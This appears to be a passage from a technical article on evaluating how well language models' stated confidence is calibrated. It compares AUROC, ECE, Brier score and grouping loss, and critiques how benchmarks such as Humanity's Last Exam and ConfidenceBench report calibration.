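In the two-group example, 100 questions give an honest model 45 right and 5 wrong answers in the first group, and 10 right and 40 wrong in the second. That makes 55 × 45 = 2,475 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 40 = 1,800 pairs, and 625 pairs are ties, so

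AUROC = (1,800 + 312.5) / 2,475 = 0.854.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. Replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.02 and 0.01 would leave it at 0.854, although the new reports would be useless as probabilities.

AUROC can also fall when a model improves. If the model learns to answer 60% of the second group correctly instead of 20%, and honestly reports 0.6 there, its AUROC drops to 0.70. Its Brier score also worsens, from 0.125 to 0.165, because answers with a 60% chance of being right are less predictable than answers with a 20% chance. Accuracy rises from 55% to 75%, so a report should include it alongside any measure of a model's confidence in its own answers.

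### What chance would produce

An ECE means little without the number of cases and the type and number of bins. Someone who has the individual reports can simulate how large an ECE chance alone would produce. They treat each report as the true probability, draw an artificial outcome for each case, and compute the ECE with the original bins. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated predictor with those reports would get.

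Lane describes a related method, consistency resampling, which also redraws the reports. The share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one is a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. Lane warns that with a large enough sample the test will always reject this hypothesis, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. The size of the miscalibration therefore matters more than whether the test rejects.

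A reader who has only the published summary can use a rough limit. With m bins and n cases, an honest predictor's expected ECE is at most about

0.8 × √(mv/n),

where v is the average of r(1 − r) and never exceeds 0.25. For 15 bins and 500 cases, the limit is 0.07. An ECE far below the simulated range is also a warning sign, because it suggests that someone fitted the reports to the test outcomes.

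### Differences among cases with the same report

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that everyone in one part of such a group could have cancer, while only 20% of another part do. If the two parts are equally large, the group's Brier score is 0.24, but reporting the true rates of 1 and 0.2 would have scored 0.08. They call the difference of 0.16 the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same report.

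Their split of a proper score is

score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss,

where the irreducible loss is what the true probabilities would score. The last two terms add up to refinement, so neither refinement nor resolution reveals how much of the remaining loss better reports could remove. Accuracy doesn't reveal it either. A classifier that reports 0.7 for cases with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, in equal numbers, is calibrated and makes the best possible yes-or-no predictions, yet every one of its reports is wrong.

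Nobody can observe the true probabilities, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar reports, split them by their features, and compare how often the event happens in each part. If the frequencies are 0.6 and 0.8 in two equal parts, the grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. Their estimator subtracts the differences caused by binning unequal reports together and corrects for sampling noise. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data.

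The bound depends on the features chosen for the split. If they are unrelated to the outcome, the estimate will be near zero however large the loss is. Lane describes a diagram that plots two such parts for every bin, and notes that it requires access to the features. For a language model, an easy first split is by the subject of the question. For example, one can check whether answers with a confidence near 0.8 are as accurate in law as in chemistry.

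### The procedure applied to three predictors

The next table applies the procedure to the two-group example. The chance level assumes a random sample of 1,000 questions and treats each predictor's reported probabilities as the true ones. All other figures are population values.

| | Honest | Constant | Slightly too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.2475 | 0.1275 |
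| Improvement over the constant | 0.1225 (49%) | 0 | 0.12 (48%) |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Reports, half of the questions each | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 only | 0.95 and 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.854 | 0.5 | 0.854 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| ECE by chance | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Grouping loss | 0 | 0.1225 | 0 |

The slightly high predictor's ECE of 0.05 is about four times its chance level, so 1,000 questions are enough to detect the miscalibration. With 50 questions, the chance level would be about 0.05, so the same ECE would not be evidence of miscalibration.

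### What benchmarks publish

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 very hard academic questions, and models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The main results table gives accuracy and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy over bins, but no proper score. Later benchmarks follow this pattern.

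| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4 | 80 |

The missing score matters little when calibration errors are this large, because a model's Brier score is never below the square of its RMS calibration error. GPT-4o's Brier score must be at least 0.89² = 0.79, while always reporting its accuracy as its confidence would score 0.026. This argument works only for large errors, because a model with a calibration error near zero can have any Brier score from excellent to about as poor as that constant report's.

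The accuracy and calibration error columns also carry much the same information. For seven of the eight models that Phan and colleagues list, the two add up to between 88 and 94 points. We would expect this if the models stated about 90% confidence on nearly every question, since the error would then be roughly 90 minus the accuracy.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrects faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam. On the revised questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45, so the sum of the two hardly changed. The faulty questions had made the model look less accurate and less calibrated than it was.

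The selection of questions has a similar effect. The organisers accepted questions only if several leading models failed them. Suppose a calibrated model states 0.7 on many questions and gets 70% right. If an organiser keeps only the questions it missed, its stated confidence on those questions is still 0.7, but its accuracy is zero. This can't fully explain the published errors, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not used as filters. Models often fail the same questions, though, so the selection may still have affected their results. Calibration error on such an exam is therefore a poor guide to calibration on ordinary questions.

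*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the same method with 398 problems and sets the bin parameter β to 40. *AssertBench* (2025) includes code for this kind of measure, where β is the number of cases per bin after sorting by confidence. With bins of fixed size, an honest predictor has an RMS error of about √(v/β) by chance, where v is again the average of r(1 − r). For reports near 0.5 and bins of 40, this error is about 0.08, and adding problems doesn't reduce it.

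One advantage of the measure over ordinary ECE is that its square is truthful on a fixed batch if ties fall into bins at random. This follows from the argument of Hartline and colleagues, because the bins hold equal numbers of cases and the measure squares the gaps. However, the measure doesn't penalize wrong answers if the confidence is accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong at 0% confidence has zero calibration error, so the measure does not show how often a model makes things up.

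*ConfidenceBench* comes closer to the full procedure. Its main metric is the Brier score, and it also reports accuracy, ECE, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, and confidence distributions for some models. Fifteen models answered its 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each, and one volunteer with internet access answered them once. The last two columns here follow from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

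| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant's Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.024 |
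| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but Gemini is right more often, while Opus's confidence gives a user twice as much information beyond its accuracy as Gemini's does. ECE also wrongly ranks Sonnet 4.5 ahead of Opus 4.5, which has the better Brier score and the larger improvement over accuracy alone.

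ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, the 0.1875 that a random guesser would score by always stating 25%. Opus 4.1 does worse than that, although it does better than a constant report of its own accuracy. The random guesser has the lower score because its failures are easier to predict. A baseline at each model's own accuracy avoids this, but it has to stand next to the accuracy itself.

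The ECE figures at the top of the table may be mostly noise. With 200 questions per run and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor with a Brier score of 0.10 could have an expected ECE of up to about 0.06.

Some researchers count confident mistakes instead. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests models from six laboratories on questions that require searching for evidence. Of 167 wrong answers in the condition with buried evidence, 120 had a stated confidence above 80%. This count is easy to understand but leaves out the right answers. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was always 90% would have all of its wrong answers above 80%. The paper's tables of accuracy at each confidence level are better evidence of overconfidence. They show that the models were right far less often than their stated confidence implied.

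### Newer ways of reporting

Chidambaram and Ge propose a calibration-sharpness diagram, which draws a band around the usual calibration curve. The width of the band at each confidence is the proper score there minus its calibration part, and a shaded plot shows how often the model gives that confidence. In their ImageNet test, wide bands showed the information lost by mean replacement and histogram binning. But hard questions also widen the band, so readers need a second model or a constant for comparison to tell pooling from unpredictability.

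*Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) gives a truthful measure that squares the total error in each equal-sized bin. By the earlier variance argument, its expected value for honest reports does not depend on the number of bins. This makes the chance level easy to state and removes one way for an analyst to choose a flattering result. The measure can't replace the proper score, though, because it still fails the test of the three predictors. With ten bins and more than about 490 questions, it ranks the constant predictor above the slightly high one.

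*GRACE* (2025) compares models with people on quiz questions that reveal clues one at a time. Its CalScore adjusts a model's calibration error for how well human teams did, which increases the error of every model tested. The comparison exposes confident mistakes on questions that people handle well. Its drawback as a check on honesty is that the same reports and outcomes would get a different score if stronger teams had played.

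Some recalibration papers have dropped ECE from their headline results. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an ensemble, a set of networks whose predictions are averaged, by fitting two numbers to minimize log loss. One is a temperature, and the other scales the disagreement among the networks. The paper reports log loss, AUROC and the number of classes needed to include the right one with a given probability. On text classification, log loss fell by up to 15% and the gap between AUROC and 1 by up to 40%.

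Those measures suit the method because stretching the disagreement can improve which cases get the highest confidence, and ECE may not reflect that improvement. A percentage cut in log loss is harder to judge because its size depends partly on how much of the loss is irreducible. A 15% cut in a log loss of 0.40 removes 0.06, which is 60% of the reducible loss if 0.30 is irreducible, but about 17% if only 0.05 is.
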